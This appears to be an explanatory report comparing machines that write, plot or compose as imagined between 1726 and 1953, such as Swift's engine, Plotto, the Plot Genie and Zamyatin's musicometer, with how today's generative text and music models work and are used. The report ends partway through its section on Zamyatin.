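# Machine artists and writers as imagined in the early twentieth century, and how generative AI arrived

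## What is compared, and how generative models arrived

A generative model is a program that is trained on a large body of human work and produces new text, images or music resembling it. Such programs reached the general public in the early 2020s. Decades earlier, between about 1910 and 1953, novelists, cartoonists, artists, inventors and an American musicians' union imagined machines that write, draw or compose, when no machine did any of these things well. This report examines what they got right.

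The evidence comes from eight cases from those years, including plot-making devices sold to working writers, a music machine in a Russian novel, a union's advertising campaign, and fiction by George Orwell and Roald Dahl about mechanised authorship. Judging these cases requires some knowledge of the machines that engineers eventually built, so the report describes those machines first.

### How the models work

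A large language model is a generative model trained to predict the next piece of a text, a word or part of a word, from what precedes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred independent experts helped to write, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of a passage, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its "weights") to improve later predictions. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting program will continue any text it is given. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the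 kinds of answer that people prefer.

A person uses the model by typing a prompt, an instruction in ordinary words. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it, and the calculation repeats with the longer text. In *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?*, McCray compares this to a radically more powerful version of a phone's autocomplete. The comparison is accurate about the mechanism but gives little idea of the results. Nobody gives the model rules for writing a sonnet, but if the examples it learned from include enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry, it picks up the patterns and can produce more in the same style.

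A diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, is trained to turn random noise into a picture step by step. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the two processes involved. In the first, a program repeatedly fades a real image very slightly and adds a little random noise, until no trace of the original remains. In the second, a neural network learns to remove noise from images at every level of damage, from nearly clean to pure static. The trained network can then start from new random static and turn it into a picture. In generators that work from a written description, the network receives the prompt along with the noisy image at each step, as *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) explains, so each removal of noise moves the image towards something that fits the words. Engineers use the same method for video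 and sound. Some music generators work this way, and others predict sound piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text.

Both methods extract patterns from finished human work, unlike an older and much simpler device, the combinatorial machine, which makes new works by choosing and joining items from fixed lists. *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine* (Sharples, 2023) describes a real one that Londoners could see in 1845 for a shilling. Clark, a Somerset printer, had spent thirteen years on the machine, a clockwork cabinet called the Eureka. It had six drums, each carrying 15 to 20 Latin words encoded as wires of different lengths. The drums always supplied an adjective, a noun, an adverb, a verb, a noun and an adjective, in that order, and Clark had chosen every word to fit the metre. Pulling a lever spun the drums, which stopped more or less at random, and a line of hexameter appeared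 in the windows at the front. With about a hundred words in total, the machine could produce 26,265,600 different lines (15 × 16 × 16 × 18 × 19 × 20).

Sharples also asked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, for original Latin verse. The Latin was well formed but the metre was wrong. The Eureka, by contrast, could hardly get the metre wrong, apart from a few faulty words, but it could produce only what Clark had already put on a drum. Many of the machines imagined before 1953 are more like the Eureka than like GPT-3.

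### From GPT-2 to December 2026

In 2017 the AI researcher Janelle Shane trained a neural network to generate recipes, one of which was called "Artichoke Gelatin Dogs" (Longreads, 2026). In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote passable paragraphs. The company released a small version but withheld the large one until November, saying it was too dangerous because people might use it to produce fake news. Montfort's *The Living History and Surprising Diversity of Computer-Generated Text* describes these events and the next model, GPT-3, which was finished about a year later and licensed exclusively to Microsoft. These early systems only continued the text a user gave them.

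Pictures came next, though researchers had been generating images by several methods for years. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, dates the start of the field's move out of its niche to 2014. The important step for the public was joining image models to text models, which let people ask for a picture in words. OpenAI showed such a system, DALL-E, in January 2021 but largely withheld it from the public. Access widened in 2022 with DALL-E 2 in April, Midjourney in July, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run at home, in August.

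ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022. It let the public chat with a language model on a website, and the model had been trained further to answer questions rather than continue the text. Music generators came last. In January 2023, Google described MusicLM, which turns a written description into a recording. In December 2023, the start-up Suno opened a website that makes whole songs, including vocals, and its rival Udio did the same in April 2024. Generators of text, pictures and songs had all arrived in a little over five years, from GPT-2 to Udio.

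According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, general-purpose AI systems could by then make photorealistic images, short high-definition videos and pieces of music from simple prompts, and almost a billion people used such systems. The number of users has since passed a billion. The report also said that AI could not carry out independent projects lasting several days. As of December 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools with little supervision, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

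### An old idea, and why the cases stop in 1953

The idea of a writing machine is much older than the twentieth century. In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726; Standard Ebooks edition), a professor shows Gulliver a frame twenty feet square, filled with bits of wood that carry every word of the language. Forty pupils turn forty iron handles to rearrange the words. Thirty-six of them then look for three or four words in a row that might make part of a sentence, and the other four write them down. The professor promises that with this engine "the most ignorant person" could write books of philosophy, poetry or law, and he asks for public money to build five hundred more. *Wordmills*, the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on novel-writing machines, treats the engine as a sign of Swift's low opinion of textbooks and probably the earliest story of its type. It describes most such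 stories as insults, in which an author invents a writing machine to suggest that other people's work is so formulaic that a machine might as well have produced it. The magazine *Punch* made the same joke about the Eureka in 1845, mocking schoolboys who ground out Latin verse by rote by reporting that Eton, Harrow and Rugby had ordered several of the machines. This motive limits how much foresight one can read into a story, because an author can invent a machine to mock hack writers without believing that anybody could build it.

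The cases stop at 1953 because by then a writer could look at a real machine that wrote. Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist, had written a program that made the Manchester University computer compose love letters. According to Columbia University Libraries, it used about seventy words and a simple template (*you are my* adjective noun, and so on), enough for around three hundred billion different letters. McCray puts the figure only in the tens of billions. McCray also places the program in 1953, the year of Dahl's story, but the catalogue entry for Bodleian Libraries' *'Love Letters' program, 1952* dates Strachey's notes to probably late 1952, because they refer to a computing meeting held that September. Link (2006) reports in *There Must Be an Angel* that the letters hung on the notice board of the university's computer department from August 1953 to May 1954. One of them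 reads, "My affection curiously clings to your passionate wish."

Strachey's program still worked by combining words, as the Eureka had, but it ran on a computer, worked faster and used English. Other text-generating programs followed. By 1961 the linguist Victor Yngve had a program with 77 grammatical rules that produced sentences in the style of a children's book about a train. Later writers who imagined machine authors, such as Isaac Asimov in 1956 and Stanisław Lem in 1965, could therefore extrapolate from programs that already existed. Earlier writers had to guess from clockwork, player pianos, printing presses and calculating machines.

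### Four questions, and what counts as foresight

It would be easy to ask of each case only whether somebody "predicted AI art", and the answer would nearly always be yes. Four narrower questions do more work:

- **Capability.** What could the imagined machine make, and how good was it?
- **Form.** How did it work, who owned and operated it, and what did the user do?
- **Social reaction.** How did people respond to the machine and to its products?
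- **Labor.** What happened to the people who had made art for a living?

Each work is rated on each question as foreseen, partly foreseen or missed. Foreseen means that the work describes a feature specifically enough that it could have been wrong, and that events up to December 2026 match the description. Partly foreseen means that events match only some of the description, or that the work has the right result but the wrong means. Missed means that the work got the feature wrong or didn't mention it. The distinction matters because never thinking about wages is different from expecting them to rise.

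Swift's engine can serve as a trial of the comparison. Swift partly foresaw the capability. His professor promises that a person with no learning will be able to write books on any subject, which is close to what a chatbot user can now do, but the engine has so far produced only several volumes of broken sentences. Swift also foresaw the form, but only just. The engine shuffles words blindly and boys look for the sense, but the professor has counted the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in existing books. That is a crude statistic taken from human writing, which is also where language models begin. The only social reaction is Gulliver's mock compliments, and the engine employs forty pupils for six hours a day without putting any author out of work. Social reaction and labor therefore count as misses by omission. Swift partly foresaw two of the four points, a modest result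 for a passage so often quoted as a prophecy.

The labor scores are the least certain in every case. ChatGPT was four years old at the end of 2026, and effects on whole professions can take longer than that to appear. Some of today's misses may be judged differently in 2035.

These scores are also limited because stories are not forecasts in the strict sense. A strict forecast names an event, a date and a probability, for example a 70 percent chance that a computer-written novel wins a given prize by 2030. Anyone can check it when the date comes, and researchers have used many such forecasts to measure how accurate serious forecasters are. A story doesn't commit its author to an event, a date or a probability. Any date in it may be there for the plot or the laugh, as with the American cartoonist H. T. Webster, who in 1923 drew a cartooning machine for the year 2023. So it makes no sense to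 credit novelists for timing or mark them down for overconfidence.

The description can be scored, especially the conditional part: if such a machine existed, who would own it, what would it be used for, and who would lose by it? Fiction may have an advantage here, because a plot needs somebody to run the machine and somebody to suffer from it, whereas an engineer writing about the future of computers can leave both out. McCray argues that a 1949 reader of *Giant Brains*, Edmund Berkeley's popular book on computers, would easily have accepted that computers would shrink and spread, but would have been stunned to learn that they would upend publishing, film and music. That may be true of Berkeley's readers, but McCray's own essay begins with Dahl, who imagined a computer upending publishing only four years later.

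The remaining danger is hindsight selection, the error of judging past foresight by the predictions remembered because they came true. The *Wordmills* entry comes close to this error when, after describing dozens of stories about writing machines, it concludes that they appear to represent one science-fiction prediction that has come true. Because the entry is only about writing machines, it leaves out stories about anything else. *Radium Age AI* (Glenn, 2022) takes a wider sample, describing fourteen works of fiction about intelligent machines published between 1909 and 1933. Their machines run apartments, nurse babies, govern the world and drive humanity into caves, but no machine's main job is making art.

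The same selection happens within a single book. In the academy where Gulliver sees the writing engine, he also meets men who are extracting sunbeams from cucumbers, building houses from the roof down and softening marble for pillows. People cite the writing engine as a prediction and ignore the other projects. The eight cases here were picked because they concern art, so they cannot yield a success rate for the predictions of their time, and a high score for one of them is little evidence that its author could have foreseen anything else. They can still show which details people got right once they had imagined a machine artist, as long as the count includes the details they got wrong.

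## Plot machines sold to writers, 1916 to 1931

By 1916 an American could patent a writing machine, an idea that had been a joke in 1726, and expect authors to buy it. Silent film studios needed a steady supply of stories, and so did the pulp magazines, cheap fiction periodicals that paid about a penny a word. The journalist and playwright Arthur Blanchard, the dime novelist William Wallace Cook and the struggling screenwriter Wycliffe Hill all offered help to the people who wrote for them. Columbia University Libraries' *Case 3* traces their methods back to Ramon Llull, who in 1305 devised diagrams for combining ideas such as goodness and greatness into theological claims. Llull wanted proofs, whereas Cook and Hill were selling to writers who had deadlines to meet.

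All three products were combinatorial machines. People could buy them, or at least read the patent, so one can compare the claims made about them with the machines themselves, which is impossible for a machine in a novel.

### Blanchard's rollers and Cook's book

Blanchard patented his "Thinking Machine" in 1916 and marketed it as the Movie Writer. It was a small box with six paper rollers carrying about 1,600 words. According to the New England Historical Society's *Arthur Blanchard Tries To Change Hollywood With His Thinking Machine*, the rollers supplied an adjective, a noun, a verb and another noun, then two words for the resolution and the ending. One spin gave "cowardly, author, deceives, editor, anguish, rejection."

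Futility Closet's *A Story Machine* (2015) quotes the patent's six-word example: aged, aviator, bribes, cannibal, carousal, escape. Blanchard expanded these words into a story in which an old aviator lands on a desolate island after a long flight, meets a cannibal and bribes him to stay safe. Later there is a carousal, and the aviator escapes. Blanchard added the long flight, the island and the reason for the bribe himself. He left the writer to fill the interim between the bribe and the carousal, which he called "full of possibilities as a basis of a story".

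The press made larger claims for the device. Under the headline "Brains No Longer Necessary", the trade paper *Editor and Publisher* credited it with devising novels and plays, constructing newspaper headlines and solving personal problems, in an article quoted in Mental Floss' *Arthur Blanchard's 'Thinking Machine' Was the Random Story Generator of 1916*. These claims were absurd for a device that held 1,600 words on rollers, but people now ask chatbots to do all of these things. Newspapers were still covering Blanchard's invention in 1921, as Afflictor's *Old Print Article* records, but Mental Floss reports that nobody ever mass-produced it, and no film is known to have come from it.

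Cook's *Plotto* (1928), a book, was far more elaborate. Cook had once written 54 novels in a year, and he spent five years setting down his method. He held that a purpose opposed by an obstacle yields a conflict. Wood's *Plot devices* (2003), a survey of these aids, explains how readers used the book. A chart offered 15 kinds of protagonist, 62 situations and 15 outcomes, which combined into 13,950 three-line "masterplots". The reader then turned to 1,462 numbered conflicts, many with variants, each followed by the numbers of conflicts that might come next. Letters stood for characters and objects, such as A for the hero, B for the heroine and X for a mysterious object.

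In November 1928 the *Auckland Star* covered Plotto in *Man of Iron*, an article about robots now archived on Papers Past. The newspaper called Plotto a "Robot romancer", reported that it combined 1,800 formulae "automatically", and repeated Cook's claim that it could develop several million original novels. Cook had opened a school on Broadway to teach it. He was more careful in his instruction booklet, where he complained that some very knowing people had mistaken Plotto for a mechanism that produced a ready-made plot. He wrote that it only suggested situations and that the storyteller supplied the art. The Marginalian's *Plotto* (2012) reports that the young Alfred Hitchcock sent to America for a copy and that the creator of Perry Mason claimed to have learned a great deal from it.

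### What the Plot Robot was

Hill turned to plot machines after the director Cecil B. DeMille rejected one of his scripts, in about 1915, because it had no plot. He then found a list of 36 dramatic situations by the French critic Georges Polti, added one of his own ("A Miracle"), and in 1919 published *Ten Million Photoplay Plots*. A 1922 advertisement, quoted in Slate's *The 37 Basic Plots, According to a Screenwriter of the Silent-Film Era* (2015), promised readers a cure for their "sick script". The Plot Robot followed in 1931. Gizmodo's *This Depression-Era Hollywood Robot Was Built to Write Screenplays* reprints a report from the March 1931 issue of *Modern Mechanix*, a popular technology magazine. The report credited the robot with thought, "a soul of a kind" and creative imagination.

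Later accounts disagree about whether Hill's device was a machine. According to a profile of Hill in Slate, it was a mechanical robot whose "whirring gears" mixed story elements from a series of tapes, and Hill turned to books and a spinner only after the robot failed to catch on. The Marginalian describes the device as a cardboard wheel.

The evidence that the Plot Robot was a cardboard device is much better than the evidence that it was an actual robot. *Introducing the Plot Genie*, from Bold Venture Press, which reprints Hill's books, describes it as a wheel behind a picture of a genie, with numbers showing through a small window in the genie's crystal ball. Columbia University Libraries also describe a paper wheel. Wood gives the steps of an early version called the Plot Robot, and they nearly match the eight story elements that *Modern Mechanix* listed for the supposed robot.

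The description of the tapes, by contrast, comes from newspapers. In *The Irish Times' Press-Button Authorship (1931)*, a columnist repeated a New York paper's report of a device named "Shakespeare's Ghost" that chose from a series of tapes and outlined a story in twenty minutes. Hill may have built a device like this to show reporters, but none of these accounts explains how it would have worked or mentions a buyer. Writers instead used a cardboard wheel and a book of lists, which Hill sold as the *Plot Genie*.

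### One plot, step by step

The wheel had the numbers 1 to 180 on it in random order. The writer turned it, read a number through the window, wrote it on a form and looked it up in the list for that step. Wood gives the results of one complete run, which are shown below beside some of the questions they don't answer.

| Step | Number | Entry in Hill's list | Left to the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
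| Locale | 5 | Farm | Where, and when? |
| Character | 153 | Publisher | Why is he on a farm? |
| Beloved | 62 | Mystic's daughter | How do they meet? |
| Problem | 44/4 | Must recover lost information, opposed by distance | What information? |
| Love obstacle | 62 | She doubts his endurance | What has he failed at? |
| Complication | 136 | An illicit affair threatens a loved one's happiness | Whose affair? |
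| Predicament | 9 | People who want the information threaten an abduction | Whom do they threaten? |
| Crisis | 77 | A loved one proves to be a murderer | Who died? |
| Climax | 29 | The slain or wounded loved one is the enemy in disguise | How did nobody notice? |

Hill's method was to keep asking how and why until the entries connected. A writer might decide that the publisher is hiding on the farm, that the missing information is a witness's address in a distant city, and that the murderer is his own brother. The last two entries are harder, because the wheel doesn't show whether the loved one who killed somebody and the loved one who turns out to be an enemy are the same person.

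Sometimes a writer had to discard an entry. In *Give that wheel a spin and write your bestseller!*, Lyles describes getting a photographer, an adventuress and a wealthy home, then skipping the crisis step because every option was a catastrophe and a religious war would not fit into a drawing-room comedy. A person had to notice the mismatch because the lists didn't show which entries belonged together.

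### How short lists make ten million plots

Hill advertised 10,494,360 plots, which is exactly 3,240 × 3,239, the number of ways to pick one item from a list of 3,240 and then a different one. If Hill calculated it that way, he needed only 3,240 short entries, and he counted every pair twice, once in each order.

The *Plot Genie* lists multiply even faster. Nine steps with 180 choices each give 180⁹ combinations, or about 200 quintillion (a 2 followed by twenty zeros). Nearly all of these are close variants of one another. Replacing the farm with each of the other 179 locales gives 179 new plots, but a reader would recognise the same story. For any one plot, 9 × 179 = 1,611 others differ from it in a single entry. The total also includes combinations whether or not their entries make sense together. Each result is a set of nine phrases, with no scene, dialogue or finished sentence.

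Plotto was a better test of the combinatorial idea, because Cook had recorded which conflicts could follow which. In *Plotter*, Eger, Potts and colleagues (2015) put the book on a computer. They counted 1,852 plot fragments and made each a point in a network, with arrows to the fragments Cook had listed as possible successors. The program follows random arrows from point to point until it meets a dead end, reaches a length the user has set, or stops by chance. It also carries out Cook's instructions for changing characters. In fragment 1457, for example, A-9 accuses the hero of stealing a document, which then turns up in a book A-9 has been reading. Fragment 1337 may follow, in which the hero stumbles over a murdered man. Cook connected these two fragments with a note telling the user to make the dead man A-9, so the hero finds his accuser's body.

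Over longer stretches, the plots become inconsistent. In one of Plotter's sample plots, the heroine's apparent suicide turns out to be murder, and she then drops out of the plot. The hero joins a secret society of red-haired men and sends a bomb that reaches his friend by mistake. He believes he has killed the friend, is astounded to meet him alive, and in the next fragment feels certain that somebody else has murdered him. Eger and colleagues attribute this to the program's lack of memory, since each step depends only on the current fragment. They considered a branching structure in which every path would be consistent, but it would allow much less reuse of fragments. Even a consistent plot would have been only an outline for somebody to write up.

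On the four questions, the sellers and their publicists partly foresaw the capability. They named many of the right tasks, though their machines could do almost none of them. They also partly foresaw the form, a cheap personal tool that offers suggestions for its owner to select and revise, but they had the wrong mechanism. The columnist in The Irish Times foresaw the social reaction, expecting readers to have trouble deciding whether a thriller's plot came from an author's brain or from "mere cogs and levers". Readers of fiction now have that problem. The sellers did not foresee the effect on labor. They advertised the machines as a way to help buyers sell stories, and did not consider what an editor would pay once every writer owned the same wheel.

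### Old books as raw material

A better guess about the mechanism had appeared decades earlier, in George Gissing's novel *New Grub Street* (1891). Marian Yule, who does literary drudgery for her father in the British Museum's reading room, sees a newspaper advertisement for a "Literary Machine" and hopes it is an automaton that will replace "such poor creatures as herself". The machine is actually a device for holding books. In the passage, reproduced by QuoteWise, she thinks some Edison will surely build such an automaton soon. It would take in some old volumes and return them "reduced, blended, modernised into a single one" for readers of her day.

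Blanchard, Cook and Hill all made lists by hand. Gissing's automaton has no lists, and everything it needs is already in the books.

The mathematics for doing this began in 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants. About 43 percent were vowels, but the next letter was a vowel only 13 percent of the time after a vowel and 66 percent of the time after a consonant. Knowing one letter therefore improves a guess about the next. Markov wanted to show that the laws of probability extend to events that depend on one another, and he had no interest in writing machines. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon used the same idea to produce text, choosing each word according to how often it follows the one before. One of his results begins "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer".

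Shannon's sentence and the plots from *Plotto* go wrong for the same reason, which is that each step depends only on the one before it. Cook had to think of every link between steps himself, and adding more took more years of work. Markov got his figures by counting, so anyone with more text could produce more of them.

Hand-made systems always had this limit. Veale's *Déjà Vu All Over Again* (2017) credits Plotto with anticipating much of the artificial intelligence of the 1960s and 1970s, when programmers wrote out knowledge as explicit rules. Veale's own story generator joins more than 3,000 ready-made plot segments, and he had to supply templates for each of more than 800 verbs to turn the result into sentences.

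A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, and most longer sequences never occur in any library, so a table of counts has no data on them. A large language model uses trained weights instead of such a table. The weights give similar predictions for similar contexts, so the model can continue a passage that nobody has written before. It also takes thousands of preceding words into account, so a character who comes back from the dead on one page will usually still be alive on the next. Because it predicts words, it produces prose instead of plot summaries.

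Gissing was therefore right about the raw material but wrong about much of the rest. His automaton turns a "given number" of books into one, whereas a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text and then answers requests that may not resemble any particular book in it. Nobody in the passage gives the machine a prompt. A user today can paste in several old novels and ask for a modern one that blends them, but this is only one small use among many. Marian also thinks the problem is "comparatively such a simple one", but solving it took more than 130 years.

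### Whether machine help makes stories alike

Hill sold his wheel as a remedy for repetitive plots. Smithsonian Magazine's *1919 manual guides screenwriters through 37 basic plots* quotes his complaint from that year that so many screenwriters fell back on adultery "to the exclusion of all others". He later argued that an author's imagination suggests ideas that countless other writers have already used, and that using a random number avoids this. Critics of Polti had argued the opposite, that counting and classifying situations would kill imagination.

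Hill's argument has some experimental support, at least as a comparison with language models. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had 36 people work on creative tasks with ChatGPT and with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic suggestions, drawn at random. People produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, with ChatGPT, but different people's ideas were more alike than with the cards.

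The best-known test with stories is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some with one plot idea from GPT-4, and some with up to five. Separate judges rated the stories by writers with up to five ideas 8.1 percent higher for novelty than those by unaided writers. But stories written with one AI idea were 10.7 percent more similar to each other than unaided stories were.

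Studies from 2025 found the same narrowing with other tasks and models. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, reanalysed experiments in which people invented things with or without the chatbot. Nine people who used ChatGPT to invent a toy made from a brick and a fan independently named it "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In *Echoes in AI*, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3 generate alternative versions of 100 short stories by human authors. The same plot elements recurred across the machine versions, even between the two models, while the plot turns in the human originals rarely reappeared. Switching to a competitor's model may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver.

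The method is part of the cause, since a program that favours likely continuations will favour common ones. Post-training seems to add to the effect. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the original GPT-3.

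The effect is not inevitable. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment but had the model write its plot ideas in the roles of ten invented people with different backgrounds, ways of thinking and favourite genres. On a scale where 1 means identical, ideas from the same persona had an average similarity of 0.92, and ideas from different personas 0.20. People who wrote from this mixed pool produced stories as varied as those of people without AI. All of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. As with Hill's wheel, the variety came from a list drawn up in advance, in this case a list of characters, but the language model could also make each entry into a story, which the wheel could not.

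## Zamyatin's music machine in We, 1921

Unlike the plot machines, which supplied ideas and left the writing to their owners, the machine in the Russian writer Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We* produces finished music when its user turns a handle. According to Curtis's biography *The Englishman from Lebedian’* (2013), Zamyatin wrote most of the book in 1919 and 1920 and was still polishing it in July 1921. He was a marine engineer who had spent eighteen months in England during the First World War, supervising the construction of icebreakers. No publisher in Soviet Russia released the novel in his lifetime. Zamyatin's *We* (1924) first appeared in an English translation by Gregory Zilboorg, and an émigré publisher in New York released the full Russian text only in 1952.

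### The lecture in auditorium 112

*We* is set in the far future, in a city of glass whose ten million inhabitants have numbers instead of names. The narrator, an engineer called D-503, keeps a diary. The machine appears in *Record Four* of the Standard Ebooks edition, when the state assigns him to a lecture on music as mathematics. The lecturer describes a new invention, the musicometer, which lets anyone produce about three sonatas an hour "by merely rotating this handle". He says people in the past could compose only by working themselves up into inspiration, which he calls "an extinct form of epilepsy".

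To illustrate the lecturer's point, a woman called I-330 comes on stage in an old-fashioned black dress, sits down at an antique grand piano and plays Scriabin, a Russian composer who had died in 1915. The audience laughs. D-503 means to laugh too, but he feels a slow, sweet pain and senses a wild, burning sunshine unlike the mild light that comes through the city's glass. Then the man next to him chuckles, a bubble of saliva bursting on his lips, and D-503 recovers and joins in. The lecture ends with modern music, which D-503 hears with joy.

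Zamyatin himself sided with the piano. Curtis reproduces a photograph of him at the keyboard, studying a score of Scriabin's preludes. When his friend the artist Yury Annenkov praised technology, Zamyatin replied that a perfectly organised world would put its Scriabins in strait-jackets. The musicometer is therefore satire, like Swift's engine, but the scene still contains five claims that can be checked: composing will take no skill, the output will reach a stated rate, the music will come from mathematical formulas, the state will promote it, and listeners will despise what people used to compose.

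### From a prompt to a song

The first claim has come true almost word for word. Suno, the largest AI music service, advertises its app with the phrase "no instruments needed" and gives away ten songs a day. The user types a request, such as one for a rap about walking the dog. Suno and Udio return two versions for each prompt, as *Songs Made to Order* describes, and either the user or the software can write the lyrics. Google has put a song generator into Vids, its video editor for office workers, where a person describes the music, chooses a length of thirty seconds or about three minutes, and clicks a button.

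Suno keeps its design secret, but Google published the design of MusicLM, its 2023 system, which gives a good idea of the steps. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, 24,000 for each second of sound in MusicLM. Predicting them one at a time would be too slow, so a compression program first replaces each second with 600 codes, from which it can rebuild something close to the original sound. A second network has learned to match recordings with descriptions, so that "sad violin" and a recording of a sad violin produce similar lists of numbers. Further networks, working much like a language model, use the description to predict a rough outline of the piece at 25 codes a second, and then fill in the detailed codes. The compression program turns these codes back into sound. Google trained the predicting networks on 280,000 hours of music.

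Suno's users don't have to choose a chord, but they do more than turn a handle. Nobody can ask the musicometer for a sad sonata or a shorter one. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno's newest models, v6, accept text, audio, images and video, and let people change a single line of a lyric. Musical skill also remains useful. The songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with his producers.

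### Three sonatas an hour

Hugging Face's *Suno API*, an outside developer's description of how to run Suno from other software, gives a typical wait of about 110 seconds for two tracks. Sending each request as soon as the last one finished would produce about 65 tracks in an hour (3,600 ÷ 110 × 2), or 22 times the musicometer's output. The 110-second wait is for models older than v6, which Suno describes as faster.

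Songs are shorter than most sonatas, though, so it is fairer to compare minutes of music. Three sonatas an hour is one every twenty minutes, which is about how long many sonatas last. Zamyatin may have pictured a machine that plays its music while composing it, like a barrel organ, and so produces an hour of music per hour. At three minutes each, 65 songs last about three and a quarter hours, so by this measure Suno is only about three times as fast. It can now make up to eight minutes of music at once, according to Suno's *How long will my song be?*, which is enough for Scriabin's Fourth Sonata but not for most of Beethoven's.

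Machine-made music is now produced in far greater volume than the novel imagined. *Suno Guide*, a user manual updated in May 2026, puts Suno's output at 7 million tracks a day, or about 80 a second. Matching that would take about 97,000 musicometers running day and night at the novel's rate of three sonatas an hour. Zamyatin presumably chose that rate to sound absurd, but it turned out to be low. The scene counts as having foreseen the capability.

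### Formulas or recordings

D-503 admires the modern music for its "synthetic harmony", built from the formulas of Taylor and Maclaurin, two eighteenth-century mathematicians. Their series express a complicated curve as a sum of simple powers. The curve of a sine wave, for example, is

sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …

and each further term makes the sum more accurate. Since a pure musical tone is a sine wave, a machine really could calculate a tone this way. The series cannot help it choose the next note.

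In 1916 the Russian composer Arseny Avraamov, a contemporary of Zamyatin, proposed cutting the groove of a gramophone record to a chosen shape to produce sounds that no instrument had made. He also suggested calculating a sound from a mathematical model of the object that makes it. Red Bull Music Academy Daily's *Revolutionary Arseny Avraamov* (2017) describes this as a prediction of the synthesiser. Zamyatin's formula music was also a decent prediction of synthesisers and of the *Illiac Suite* of 1957, a string quartet that two American researchers composed by giving a computer random numbers and rules of harmony.

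Suno built its models differently, by showing a program millions of sound recordings to derive statistical insights. The company admits this in a court filing of October 2026, summarised in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), and also admits that it took some of the audio from YouTube. It argues that American law permits this as fair use, and the court has not yet ruled.

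Everything a trained network can do with a melody comes from recordings of people. Before training, the numbers in it are random, and it produces noise. In the novel, mathematics replaces human music altogether, and the results sound nothing like Scriabin. One could still defend Zamyatin, because a trained network is itself an enormous formula, so the lecturer is literally correct when he calls mathematics the cause and music the effect.

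AI music sounds so much like its sources that musicians and their representatives have gone to court. In July 2026 the Munich regional court ruled largely for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The judges held that the model behind the music generator Suno had memorised songs, and compared the way it stores them to an MP3 file (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). The judgment was not yet final when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported it. In November, *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées* (Loupia, 2026) described two more lawsuits, which allege that Suno's songs imitate Elvis Presley's voice and copy Eminem's lyrics even though the service refuses prompts that name an artist. Suno says it trained v6 on licensed music from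 Warner and on its users' data. Sony and Universal dispute this, and argue in another suit that the company found a roundabout way to use unlicensed music again (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

Listeners who don't know the source often can't tell AI music from music made by people. The largest test comes from the Paris streaming service Deezer. In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos had 9,000 adults in eight countries listen to three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and Deezer (2025) announced that 97 percent had failed to tell them apart. That figure overstates the difficulty, because it seems to count anyone who misjudged even one track as having failed. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right 12.5 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of these listeners did. A score so far below chance suggests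 that these particular tracks misled people, and a different three might have given a very different result.

For *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues paired songs that ordinary Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent musicians, and asked 308 listeners to judge four pairs each, for 1,232 answers. Listeners could also say that both songs came from AI, that neither did, or that they didn't know. When they picked one song as AI-generated, they were right 53 percent of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66 percent of the time for pairs similar in style. Voices were a common clue, and people who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better. None of the Suno songs was newer than February 2025. In other blind comparisons, for *Melody or Machine* (2025), songs from Udio and another generator, Riffusion, ranked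 above human compositions for realism.

The scene was partly right about the form generative AI would take. One untrained person can operate Zamyatin's machine, but its mechanism is different, the user can't make requests, and a state fills the role that private companies have today.

### Who gets laughed at

Zamyatin's own country never promoted machine music as the state in his novel does, at least not by disparaging Scriabin. In *On Literature and Art*, Anatoly Lunacharsky (1925), the Soviet commissar for culture and education, wrote that the revolutionary epoch had adopted "the great Scriabin". His post made this as close to an official view as one could get. Today companies promote machine music to sell their products, and they don't disparage human musicians. Suno's agreements with Warner and other music companies include a share of its revenue.

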